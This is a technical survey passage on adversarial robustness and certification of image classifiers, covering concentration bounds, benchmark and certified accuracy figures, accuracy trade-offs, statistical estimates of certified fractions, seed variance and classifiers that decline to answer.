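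Suppose a classifier uses one measurement to separate two equally common classes, and the measurement has a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution in each class. Both distributions have standard deviation σ, their centres are at −2σ and +2σ, and the classifier switches at 0. An input gets the wrong label if it falls more than 2σ from its class's centre towards the other class, which happens 2.3% of the time. If someone can move each input by up to 0.5σ, they can cause an error whenever the input starts more than 1.5σ from its centre in that direction, so the robust error is 6.7%.

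| Allowed change ε | Ordinary error | Correct but can be flipped | Robust error | Within ε of the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 2.3% | 4.4% | 6.7% | 6.1% |
| 1σ | 2.3% | 13.6% | 15.9% | 15.7% |
| 2σ | 2.3% | 47.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

No other single switching point gives a lower ordinary or robust error at these radii. The classes overlap, so better training wouldn't help.

The same figures hold for 3,072 features if each class has standard deviation σ in every feature and the centres are 4σ apart in Euclidean distance. Only movement parallel to the line between the centres changes an input's distance from the boundary, so a random change of length 0.5σ typically alters that distance by just 0.009σ, and the error stays at 2.3%.

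The worst-case change looks even smaller when measured in ℓ∞ distance. If the centres differ equally in all features, changing each feature by 0.036σ in the right direction moves an input 2σ towards the boundary, which is enough to produce a robust error of 50%.

### Concentration in high dimension

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality limits how far most Gaussian inputs can be from any region that isn't extremely rare. Suppose that the features are independent, each with standard deviation σ, and that a region has probability Φ(a), where Φ is the normal distribution function used for smoothing. Then the region and all points within rσ of it together have probability at least Φ(a + r).

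| Probability of the region | Widened by 1σ | Widened by 2σ | Widened by 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | at least 9% | at least 37% | at least 75% |
| 10% | at least 39% | at least 76% | at least 96% |
| 50% | at least 84% | at least 98% | at least 99.9% |

Among regions with the same probability, one with a flat boundary grows the least, and its growth matches these figures exactly.

The number of features doesn't appear in the inequality, but it determines whether a change of 2σ is large. With one feature, a typical input is about 1σ from the centre, so 2σ is a big change. With 3,072 features, a typical input is about 55σ from the centre, and two random inputs are about 78σ apart. A change of 2σ is then less than 4% of a typical input's distance from the centre, but it can move at least 76% of inputs into any given region of probability 10%.

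The length of 55σ comes from thousands of small contributions in different directions, but along any single direction the inputs vary by only about σ. A flat boundary that cuts off 10% of them is therefore just 1.28σ from the centre, however many features there are.

### From concentration to classifiers

*Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) applies this reasoning to the region where a classifier is wrong, using points on two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. It proves that if the error rate stays the same, the average distance from a point to the nearest error on its sphere shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of features. With 500 features and an error rate of 1% on the inner sphere, the average distance is at most about 0.10, while two random points on that sphere are about 1.4 apart. The result does not apply to a classifier without errors,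 such as one that classifies each point by whether its distance from the centre is above or below 1.15.

Dai and Gifford (2021) describe similar results for strings of bits in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*. If a fixed share of all strings gets the wrong label, changing a small share of the bits can turn most strings into one of them. With 10,000 random bits and an error rate of 1%, flipping about 2.3% of the bits is enough to turn 99% of strings into a mislabeled one. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) covers a wider class of distributions.

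In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018), Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi studied the distance from an input to the nearest one that the classifier labels differently, whether or not that label is wrong. They assumed that a smooth function generates images from Gaussian random numbers. Suppose that moving these numbers by one standard deviation changes the image by a distance of at most L. If a classifier divides the images into two equally likely classes, at least 95% of them are within 2L of an image in the other class. This result is weaker when L is large, as it can be for a generator that produces very different images from similar numbers.

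*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi et al., 2018) does not assume a generator and considers classes spread over all images with values between 0 and 1. If a class is spread evenly over these images and the classifier gives its label to at most half of them, then at least 99% of the class is either mislabelled or within a Euclidean distance of 1 of an image given a different label. That distance is small, since two random images with 3,072 values are about 23 apart.

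This bound weakens quickly when a class occupies less of the space. If every feature is limited to half of its range, the class becomes 2³⁰⁷² times as dense. The bound then gives no information at distances below about 26, which is more than the typical distance between two random images. Real photographs occupy far less of the space than that.

### A bound for every image classifier

Dai and Gifford avoid assumptions about the data by counting all possible digital images equally. They consider any class that contains at least one image and at most half of all images. At most one class can be larger than that, so the result covers all the others. For images of n by n pixels with h colour channels and any positive number c, the share of the class that is robust to changes in up to 2 + c√h·n values is less than

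2e^(−2c²)

In the proof, images are points in a network, and two images are linked if they differ in exactly one value. Any set of at most half the points grows quickly when one adds every point within a few links. If most images in a class were far from every other label, adding the images around them would produce a set larger than the class, which is impossible because all those images would have to belong to the class.

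With c = 1.5, the formula gives 2.2%, so at least 97% of the images in the class change their label after a small enough change. A second theorem limits the Euclidean distance for images with a given number of brightness levels. For ordinary 8-bit colour images, the two theorems give:

| Image size | Values to change | Share of all values | Sufficient Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 by 32 pixels | 85 | 2.8% | 3.4 |
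| 224 by 224 pixels | 584 | 0.4% | 6.0 |

The share of values that must be changed falls as images get larger, because the number of changed values grows with the image's width while the total number of values grows with the square of the width. Dai and Gifford also show that no general bound on the number of changed values can be much lower. Their example is a classifier that adds up all the values to check whether the image is brighter than medium grey. In larger images, many values must change to alter this classifier's label for most images in the class.

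For 32-by-32 colour images, the bound gives no information at Euclidean distances below about 1.6, and researchers usually test a radius of 0.5. The bound also gives every possible image equal weight, and almost all of them look like static. A classifier could be robust at every photograph anyone will ever take, because all those photographs would easily fit into the remaining 2% of the class.

Dai and Gifford point out that the bound also applies to people. They imagine someone who labels images shown on a screen, may leave some unlabelled, and always gives the same answer for the same image. If at least half of all images are left unlabelled because they look like static, most labelled images are close to an unlabelled one. But the difference between two close images can be visible. A line drawing alters few pixels of a blank page, and anyone can see it. The bound therefore doesn't establish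 that classifiers must make mistakes that people would find absurd.

### Whether real images follow these distributions

Concentration is harmless if the classes are far enough apart. In the earlier example, moving the centres from ±2σ to ±6σ lowers the ordinary error to about one in a billion. Even if someone can move every input by 2σ, the robust error is only about 0.003%. Each class is as concentrated as before, but almost no inputs now lie within 2σ of the boundary.

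Yang and colleagues measured the distances between classes in image datasets, and these distances suggest that the datasets are separated in this way at the usual radii. Concentration results could still apply to the broader population of images from which a dataset is drawn, though nobody has shown that real photographs meet the assumptions behind those results.

Trained networks provide more direct evidence. An early version of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of published networks tested with a standard set of attacks, includes an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that labels 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly. Under attacks with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, its accuracy falls to 0.00%, so nearly all the images it labels correctly are within 8/255 of its boundary.

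The ordinary network's failure mostly reflects where training put its boundary. The data alone can't explain it, because the best network on the leaderboard gets about 75% of images right under attack at the same radius. Training can thus move the boundary away from many images, at least far enough that strong attacks no longer reach it. Certificates support this at smaller radii, where they prove robustness for most CIFAR-10 test images.

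### Current results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the 186 networks on RobustBench with ordinary classifiers. The most robust ones scored as follows:

| Dataset | Norm and radius | Correct under attack | Correct without attack | Best ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.50% |
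| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

All three networks come from Amini and colleagues, and no network on the leaderboard is newer than 2024. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Brau and colleagues report a slightly lower record of 74%, set by Bartoldson and colleagues. Neither figure is proven, because RobustBench tests networks with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, and a stronger attack could lower the scores.

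Progress on CIFAR-10 has been steady but slow. A network from 2018 scored 44.04% at 8/255, and the best result in late 2020 was 65.87%. Under standard attacks, four of the published methods on the 2020 leaderboard scored below 2%, and one of them classified no image correctly.

Certified results are lower because an image counts only if a proof succeeds. The following figures use the Euclidean (ℓ2) distance. The Lipschitz results come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). The smoothing results come from experiments by Sun and colleagues with an earlier classifier that uses one fixed noise level.

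| Dataset | ℓ2 radius | Certified and correct | Correct without a certificate | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 81.7% | 92.7% | Lipschitz |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 55.8% | 92.7% | Lipschitz |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 57.0% | 86.6% | smoothing |
| ImageNet | 0.14 | 41.2% | 57.0% | Lipschitz |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 64.4% | 74.4% | smoothing |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 22.4% | 41.0% | Lipschitz |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 52.4% | 74.4% | smoothing |

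On ImageNet, smoothing certified more than twice as many images at a radius of 1, but it needed 10,000 runs of the classifier for each certificate, compared with one for the Lipschitz method. Hu and colleagues had to train a separate network for each of the two ImageNet radii. Sun and colleagues' own method, which adapts the noise to each image, did slightly worse than the fixed noise level at radii of 0.5 and 1.0 on ImageNet. At a radius of 2, it certified 17.0% of images, while that fixed noise level certified none.

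For CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, the best accuracy under attack is 87.28%, and the certified accuracy above is 57.0%. For a single network, certified accuracy is a lower limit on robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper limit. These two figures come from different classifiers, so the true robust accuracy of either one need not lie between them. The gap is even larger for ℓ∞ at a radius of 8/255, where the networks in the 2026 verification competition report reached at most 35.49%.

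Robust networks also make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary networks do. Bunzel estimated the difference by comparing each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design. Where the designs matched exactly, the robust networks were on average 7.92 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.52 points less accurate on ImageNet. For many CIFAR-10 networks, no ordinary version had a published accuracy, so Bunzel used the closest available design. Across all the comparisons, only two robust networks were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

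### Must robustness cost accuracy?

Tsipras and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that some of this loss of accuracy can be unavoidable. They constructed a problem where the most useful information for an accurate classifier is also the easiest to alter. In one version, the true label is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. There are also 10,000 weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.03 times the label.

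Each weak feature is almost useless on its own, but a classifier that averages them is right 99.87% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can move the weak features' averages from 0.03 to −0.03, their value for the other label. The classifier is then right 0.13% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

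No classifier can do well on both measures here. To reach an ordinary accuracy of 99%, it has to follow the weak features when they contradict the strong one, because doing so is usually correct in unaltered data. The attack creates the same contradiction, so any classifier with at least 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy at this radius.

Yang and colleagues reply that small changes can make the classes in this example overlap, but not the image classes they measured, so a classifier can be both accurate and robust on those images. They attribute the lost accuracy to training methods that don't make the scores change gradually enough near the data, or that fit the training images but don't work well on new ones.

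Bunzel's figures measure what current training methods achieve, so they don't settle the dispute. But they do show that some of the ordinary accuracy lost in making networks robust was avoidable. Between 2020 and 2024, the average ordinary accuracy of new robust CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 rose from 84.56% to 91.42%, while the best ordinary classifier stayed at 99.50%.

Prach and Lampert offer another explanation in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*. They consider the trade-off a poor explanation for images, since people are usually both accurate and robust. Their artificial problems also contain a weak feature that reveals the label, but the strong features determine the label completely. The rule connecting the strong features to the label is arbitrary, so a learner has to see nearly every combination of them to learn it, and a training set contains at most one in 64 of these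 combinations. An ordinary learner can use the weak feature instead, but a tiny change to the input erases that feature, so a robust learner can't rely on it.

They then looked for similar weak information in CIFAR-10 using principal components, which are directions in the space of images, ordered by how much the images vary along them. After they removed the first 512 of 3,072 components, only about 2% of the variation remained, but an ordinary network labelled about 85% of the test images correctly. The first 16 components contain 72% of the variation, but a network that used only these got about 43% right. When they combined the first 16 with everything after the first 512, an ordinary network reached 86% and a robust one 35%. Much of the information that makes ordinary networks accurate is therefore too weak for a robust network to use.

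This agrees with Tsipras and colleagues about the mechanism, but not about whether the stronger information would be enough if a network learned to use it. If it is enough, more training data should help. In Prach and Lampert's experiments, each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5 percentage points of certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14. Their networks could fit the training images robustly but did much worse on the test images, so a lack of capacity wasn't the obstacle. One of their designs reached either 93.2% ordinary accuracy or 61.7% certified accuracy, depending on the training objective, but not both.

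These results suggest that much of the accuracy lost today is due to too little data, though they don't rule out a smaller unavoidable loss. Using more data also takes a lot of computation. Brau and colleagues report that the 74% network used 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations in training. The trend that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to their results levels off at about 90%, and getting there would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many. A limit near 90% is consistent with their estimate that about a tenth of the attacked images no longer fit their original label.

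## From tested examples to inputs in operation

New inputs rarely fall inside a certified neighbourhood. When one does, the classifier may also be robust at that input, but with a smaller radius. If an example has a certified radius of 0.3, the classifier is robust at radius 0.1 at every input up to 0.2 away, because the smaller neighbourhood around that input lies inside the certified one. To make a claim about inputs outside the certified neighbourhoods, developers can try to cover the whole input space with certificates, or treat the tested examples as a sample and use statistics.

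### Covering the input space

Covering works only for very few features. With the ℓ∞ distance and a radius of 0.1, a neighbourhood is 0.2 wide in every feature, so five neighbourhoods cover one feature that runs from 0 to 1. Each further feature multiplies the number by five:

| Features, each between 0 and 1 | Neighbourhoods needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 25 |
| 10 | 5¹⁰, about 9.8 million |
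| 784 (a handwritten digit) | 5⁷⁸⁴, about 10⁵⁴⁸ |

With n features, each certified neighbourhood fills at most 1/5ⁿ of the input space's volume, so covering the space takes at least 5ⁿ certificates, however the neighbourhoods are arranged. For ten features, that many certificates would take 113 days at one per second.

A simple grid for the Euclidean distance needs even more points. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a paper on safety proofs for control systems, sets the spacing between grid points at 2ε/√n. For ten features and ε = 0.1, this spacing requires 16 points per feature, or about 1.1 trillion in total. According to the paper, a probabilistic certificate may be enough in many applications.

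Even with unlimited computing time, some of the checks would have to fail if the classifier has more than one label. This follows from the same chain argument that rules out global robustness.

One could try to cover only the realistic inputs. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, assume that real data lie on low-dimensional surfaces inside the much larger input space. For instance, pictures of one object that differ only in camera angle and brightness form a two-dimensional surface. The number of grid points needed to cover such a surface depends on its dimension, not on the number of pixels.

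But robustness also concerns inputs slightly off the surface. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell show that neighbourhoods can cover a flat surface completely and still miss nearly all of the space close to it. If a grid of neighbourhoods with radius ε just covers a two-dimensional surface in a space of 784 features, their formula implies that the neighbourhoods contain at most 0.4% of the volume within ε of the surface. For a ten-dimensional surface, the share is at most about three billionths.

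Larger certificates would close this gap. If every realistic input is within δ of a tested example, certificates of radius δ + ε around the tested examples cover everything within ε of the realistic inputs. But nobody has an exact description of the surface of realistic photographs, so nobody can check whether a test set comes within δ of all of it.

### The certified fraction as an estimate

Statistics avoids the need for a new input to resemble any particular tested one. Suppose that developers draw 10,000 examples independently from the inputs that their system will receive, and run a verification program on each at a fixed radius. The numbers here are invented:

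| Result | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proved robust | 9,120 | 91.2% |
| Counterexample found | 610 | 6.1% |
| Undecided | 270 | 2.7% |

The certified fraction is 91.2%. As Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, point out, such a figure is a statistical estimate even though every certificate in it is a proof. It estimates the probability that the program would certify a new input drawn in the same way. A common 95% interval for a share p measured on n examples is

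p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.912 and n = 10,000, the interval is 91.2% ± 0.56 points. If many teams repeated the evaluation with fresh examples, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true share. The formula doesn't include the number of features or the size of the input space. So ten thousand examples are enough to estimate the share to within about half a point, even though they are a negligible part of all possible images, as Izza and Marques-Silva object.

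The certified fraction can be lower than the share of examples that are truly robust. Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and certification are logically independent, so an undecided example may well be robust. The truly robust share of this sample is between 91.2%, if no undecided example is robust, and 93.9%, if all of them are. With sampling error included, the share among future inputs is between about 90.6% and 94.4%, at 95% confidence.

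Dropping the undecided examples and reporting 9,120 out of 9,730, or 93.7%, would be wrong. It assumes that undecided examples are robust as often as the others, but programs tend to leave examples undecided when they are close to the boundary. Testing forty thousand examples would halve the sampling error to 0.28 points, but about 2.7% of them would still be undecided. Only a better program or more time per example can reduce that share.

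### What zero failures can show

When a test finds no failures, the formula above gives an interval of zero width around 100%, so an exact calculation is needed. If a fraction q of all inputs fails, the probability that 3,000 independent examples include no failure is (1 − q)³⁰⁰⁰. For q = 0.1%, this is just under 5%. A test with no failures in 3,000 examples therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. One failure among the 3,000 raises this limit to about 0.16%.

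The number of examples grows in proportion to how rare the failures have to be:

| Failure rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Examples needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion |

An undecided example can't count as a success here. If the claim is about local robustness, all 3,000 examples need a certificate.

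Mu and Lim also recommend exact calculations, because common approximations can mislead when samples are small or rates are near 0 or 1. Their example is faulty, however. For 2 failures in 30 trials, they report that an exact test and an approximate interval give different results on whether the failure rate is above 1%. But they use the exact test to check whether the rate is below 1% and the interval to check whether it is above. If both methods are used to check whether it is above 1%, both indicate that it is, at the usual 5% level.

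### When examples are not independent

All these figures assume that each example adds new information, but consecutive video frames add little. Suppose that 3,000 frames without a failure come from 30 drives, and that the frames within a drive are so similar that either all fail or none do. The test then contains only 30 independent observations, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 9.5% instead of 0.1%.

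Milder similarity between examples also widens the interval. If the 10,000 examples came from 100 video clips with 100 frames each, and the results within a clip had a correlation of 0.5, they would give about as much information as 200 independent examples. The interval for the certified fraction would then run from about 87% to 95%. Drawing one frame from each of many drives is better than drawing many frames from a few.

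Independence also fails if the developers used the test examples to make decisions. If a team trains twenty classifiers and keeps the one with the highest certified fraction on those examples, that result is probably partly due to luck. The team needs new examples to estimate the chosen classifier's certified fraction fairly.

### When the inputs change

The estimate applies only to inputs from the distribution that the developers sampled. Suppose that 9,000 of the 10,000 examples are daylight pictures, of which 94% have a certificate, and 1,000 are night pictures, of which 66% do. Together these give the 91.2% above. If half of winter driving is in the dark, the certified fraction falls to 80%, although the classifier and the certificates haven't changed. The original interval of 90.6% to 91.8% doesn't cover this change because it accounts only for random sampling error.

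Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, suggest measuring failure rates separately for each condition and weighting them by how often the condition occurs. For an emergency braking camera, their conditions are glare, scratches on the lens and sensor noise. Developers can then recalculate the overall failure rate when the mix of conditions changes. But the figures for rare conditions are less precise. The 95% interval for the 1,000 night pictures runs from about 63% to 69%.

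Reweighting can't help with a condition that is missing from the test, such as snow, because the examples contain no direct evidence about it. Levy and Perl exclude such unfamiliar inputs from their certificates. They want a separate monitor to detect these inputs during operation and switch the system to a safe fallback, such as a controlled stop. The system's safety then depends on the monitor, which can also make mistakes.

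### When an attacker chooses the example

A local certificate covers an attacker who changes a given input by up to ε, but the average over a sample doesn't account for one who also chooses which input to change. In the invented evaluation, at least 6.1% of the examples have a counterexample. A criminal who has 50 different malicious files and can search for counterexamples can try them all. If the files fail independently at a rate of 6.1%, the probability that at least one can get past the detector is about 96%.

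Khoury and Hadfield-Menell consider an even stronger attacker, who can start from any point on the surface of realistic data. To withstand this attacker, the classifier has to be right within ε of every such point. Even certifying 100% of a finite sample isn't enough, since the attacker can look for exceptions that the sample missed.

So the same 91.2% figure can be useful for a camera used on ordinary scenes and nearly useless for a malware detector. If attackers can choose the inputs freely, developers need a claim that holds for every input, or a check on each input as it arrives.

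### Counting counterexamples instead of excluding them

Several methods test each example for a weaker property than local robustness. They allow a small share of counterexamples in a neighbourhood and estimate that share. These methods can test networks that are too large for verification programs, and their developers often describe the results as "global".

Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, estimate what they call probabilistic global categorial robustness, separately for each class. They pick a random example of the class and a random input within ε of it, and ask how likely it is that the score for that class differs by less than δ between the two. Their program, gRoMA, works as follows:

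1. It draws a number of examples of the class and keeps those that the network labels correctly.
2. Around each one, it runs the network on random changes of at most ε and records the highest score of any wrong class.
3. It fits a normal distribution to these scores, if necessary after transforming them, and uses it to estimate how often a change would cause a failure.
4. It averages the results and calculates an error margin.

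Levy and colleagues tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that was 93.7% accurate, using 100 images per class, with ε = 0.04 and δ = 0.07. Testing each class took less than 21 minutes. Robustness scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes, and they conclude that the classes differ significantly in robustness.

The data don't support that conclusion. The error margin was 5 percentage points, while the largest difference between classes was 0.39 points. The aeroplane pictures also weren't representative of aeroplanes in general, because they mostly showed one model, the Airbus A320-200, which was in the training data.

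Even the margin of 5 points relies on a strong assumption. Levy and colleagues calculated it with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a sample is likely to be from the true average. With 100 images and a margin of 5 points, the inequality gives no useful limit if results can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. They obtained error probabilities below 0.16% by assuming that all results lie within five standard deviations of the average. Rare images with very low robustness could violate this assumption without appearing among the 100.

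The percentages also measure changes in a score. As with standard robustness, the score can change only a little when the label changes, and a lot when it doesn't. Most importantly, the changes to the images are random, so the results are poor evidence about attacks.

Levy and Perl state this last restriction explicitly. They propose gRoMA as a basis for official certificates, following aviation, where engineers treat failures as random events, so the certificates would cover random faults but not deliberate attacks. As evidence of accuracy, they cite a comparison on small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, in which the underlying method's estimates were within 1% of the exact probabilities. On spelling errors in text, the scores often failed the test for a normal distribution, which invalidates the formal guarantee, although the estimates were still within 0.17 points.

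An error of that size is small for a rate of 94%, but Levy and Perl want to certify failure rates as low as one in a billion. An estimate that may be off by 0.17 points can't distinguish one in a billion from one in a thousand. They note that Hoeffding's inequality gives the required number of samples in advance, but they don't state the number, which is about 2 × 10¹⁸ for a margin of one in a billion and 99% confidence. The aviation limit is also a rate per hour of operation, while the program estimates a probability per altered image. Converting between them requires knowing how many images the system processes per hour and how many errors in a row cause an accident. Levy and Perl use a braking system to propose how to do this, and they leave the test on a real system to future work.

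### Very rare counterexamples

If only one in ten billion changes to an example alters its label, random sampling can't measure that share directly. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) instead uses multi-level splitting. This method starts with 200 random changes to an example, keeps the 10% that come closest to altering the label, and generates new changes from those. Each round reaches changes about ten times as rare as the last, so ten rounds can reach changes as rare as about one in ten billion.

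This is too slow to do for every example. In their largest test, Li and colleagues ran it on 60 of 800 examples and learned from the results how the share of counterexamples depends on the margins of ordinary random changes. They then used that relationship to predict the share for the other 740. The whole procedure took just under two hours on a desktop computer.

They used a program that generates handwritten characters in 50 classes instead of a test set. The program can supply any number of independent examples, which solves one of the problems above. But the results apply to human handwriting only as far as the program imitates it well.

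Their main result is a curve. For each tolerated share t, it gives the percentage of characters whose neighbourhood contains at most that share of inputs with a different label:

| Tolerated share t | Characters that meet it | Standard deviation over 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 95.0% | 0.4 points |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 86.4% | 0.9 points |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 73.5% | 2.8 points |

The percentage depends heavily on t, so a claim of "95% global robustness" would mean little without the value of t. Local robustness corresponds to t = 0, where the percentage can only be lower than at 10⁻¹⁵, but the curve doesn't show how much lower. As in the calculation by Sutton and colleagues, counterexamples can be very rare among random changes to many features. A character could therefore satisfy even the strictest row and still have a counterexample at half the radius.

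Li and colleagues think such small shares are tolerable, because methods such as randomised smoothing can protect a classifier whose counterexamples are rare. However, they tested the network without smoothing.

### Accuracy under random changes

Mu and Lim find these tolerated shares confusing, because developers can raise their scores by tolerating a larger share. They propose a single number, tower robustness, which is the probability that the classifier gives the correct label to a random input in the neighbourhood of a random example. They show that this is the same as ordinary accuracy on data with random noise added.

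The share of examples that are correctly classified and certified is a lower bound on tower robustness, because every input in a certified neighbourhood gets the right label. But high tower robustness doesn't imply local robustness. A classifier that mislabels 1% of every neighbourhood has a tower robustness of 99%, yet it isn't locally robust at any example.

To calculate a lower limit without proofs, Mu and Lim test for each example whether at most a share κ of its neighbours gets a wrong label, with error probability α. If a share P of the examples passes, tower robustness is above

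(1 − κ)(P − α)/(1 + α)

With κ and α at their default of 0.1, this figure can't exceed 74% even if every example passes. Making both smaller can raise the limit, so developers gain nothing by choosing larger values. But the formula treats P as known, so a claim about new inputs also has to allow for the sampling error in P.

They applied this to networks from six training methods, with 10,000 test images for each dataset. For CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, a network trained to withstand most random changes had the highest lower limit, at just over 90.6%. A network trained against attacks came second, at slightly over 80%, and one trained to be easy to certify was among the lowest. A developer who expects attacks could therefore choose the wrong network by looking only at tower robustness.

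Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, keep the local check and relax only the claim about new inputs. They check robustness on a random sample large enough to include, with high probability, a point from every sufficiently likely region of a certain kind. The required sample size doesn't depend on the number of features, the number of classes or the training method. The simple interval has the same advantage over covering the input space. The guarantee is still probabilistic and allows exceptions.

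### Training the same network again

A certified fraction applies to one set of weights. Training usually starts from random weights and presents the examples in random order, both determined by a number called the seed. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks on MNIST that differed only in their seeds. They ran α,β-CROWN on the same 100 test images for each network, with a limit of five minutes per image. They did the same for ten networks that detect frost in pictures of the surface of Mars.

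| Data and ℓ∞ radius | Average certified fraction | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST, 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST, 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost, 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars frost, 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The MNIST networks had almost identical accuracy, with an average of 99.47% and a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. One could not have predicted from accuracy which networks would have a high certified fraction.

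Le and Cao chose radii at which the average falls from high to low, where differences between seeds are easiest to see. At the usual MNIST radius of 0.1, more than ten times as large, probably almost no images would be certified for these networks, whatever the seed. The certified fraction also depends on how easily the program can analyse each network, so the networks may differ less in true robustness.

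Le and Cao compare their results with 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which reported a confidence interval. The largest improvement among them was 9.85 points, well below the variation on MNIST. This is a good reason to ask for results from several seeds, but it doesn't show that the improvements were due to luck, because Le and Cao trained their networks in the ordinary way, and networks trained for certification may vary much less.

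Le and Cao conclude that a network chosen from ten training seeds because it has the highest certified fraction may not keep its advantage on new data. They split the 100 images into two halves and checked whether the same networks did well on both. On MNIST they did, with correlations of at least 0.966, but on the Mars pictures the correlation was as low as 0.311.

The small samples could explain much of the weak correlation. With 50 images, chance alone can give the certified fraction a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, and the networks differed by less than that at most of the radii. Chance variation of that size can't explain the variation on MNIST. Installing the best of ten networks is fine as long as its developers measure its certified fraction again on images that weren't used to choose it.

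The figure also doesn't carry over to a later version of the same product. Levy and Perl require a new certificate whenever developers materially update a system or its operational domain changes. Retraining on the same data with the same program can count as a material update, even if accuracy stays at 99.4%.

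## Claims about all inputs that can be true

Certifying robustness for a fraction of inputs allows exceptions, and only a claim about every input rules them out. Since a classifier with more than one label usually can't be globally robust, researchers have weakened the property so that it can hold. They let the classifier decline to answer near its decision boundary, restrict the claim to inputs with a large confidence margin, limit changes in the scores instead of the label, or guarantee a single label within chosen regions.

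### Letting the classifier decline

Leino and colleagues give the classifier one more possible output, ⊥, which means that it declines to choose a label. Their condition, global robustness with declining, is

for all inputs x₁ and x₂: ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ε ⟹ F(x₁) = F(x₂), or F(x₁) = ⊥, or F(x₂) = ⊥

Two inputs within ε of each other can then never get different labels, though the classifier may label one and decline the other. The proof in small steps no longer leads to a contradiction. On a chain of inputs from a cat to a dog, the classifier must decline at least one input between the last "cat" and the first "dog".

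To decide when to decline, the classifier computes a score for ⊥ and lets it compete with the scores of the classes. Suppose that class j has the highest score, yⱼ, and that the score of any class i changes by at most Kᵢ per unit of distance. If the input moves by up to ε, yⱼ can fall by at most Kⱼε and a rival score yᵢ can rise by at most Kᵢε. The rival can't catch up as long as yᵢ + Kᵢε is less than yⱼ − Kⱼε, or equivalently, as long as yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε is less than yⱼ. The score for ⊥ is the largest value on the left-hand side:

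y⊥ = the maximum, over all classes i other than j, of yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε

If two classes score 4 and 1, and each score has a rate bound of 2, then y⊥ is 1 + 4ε. At ε = 0.5, y⊥ is 3, which is below 4, so the classifier returns a label. At ε = 1, y⊥ is 5, so the classifier declines. The change comes at ε = 0.75, the confidence margin of 3 divided by the combined rate of 4. Comparing y⊥ with the top score is another form of the Lipschitz certificate, so every label the classifier returns comes with a certificate of local robustness at radius ε.

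### Why half the radius is enough

For a global radius of ε, each answered input only needs a certificate with radius ε/2. By the earlier lemma, any two answered inputs with different labels must then be more than ε apart, since the midpoint between them would otherwise lie in both neighbourhoods. When the required global radius is 1, the classifier with scores of 4 and 1 can still answer because it only needs a certificate with radius 0.5.

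For a global radius of 0.1, the one-feature classifier must decline every input within 0.05 of its switch at 0.6946, from about 0.6446 to 0.7446. The training point 0.7 lies in this band, so the classifier declines an example it was trained on and would otherwise label correctly. It can answer at 0.7 only if the global radius is below about 0.0108, twice the point's distance to the boundary. With the same global radius of 0.1, a classifier that switches at 0.55 would decline inputs from 0.5 to 0.6 and answer at all five training points.

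### What declining costs

A classifier that declines every input satisfies the condition. The claim is therefore informative only alongside the share of realistic inputs that the classifier answers and the share it answers correctly. Leino and colleagues report that their method gave a correct and certified label for 63% of the MNIST test images at a Euclidean radius of 1.58. The global radius is then 3.16, but the classifier declines or mislabels the other 37%.

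The earlier results for Lipschitz certificates can be read the same way. If Hu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network declined to label any image without a certificate at a Euclidean radius of 0.14, it would never give different labels to two images within 0.28 of each other, and it would still label 81.7% of the test set correctly.

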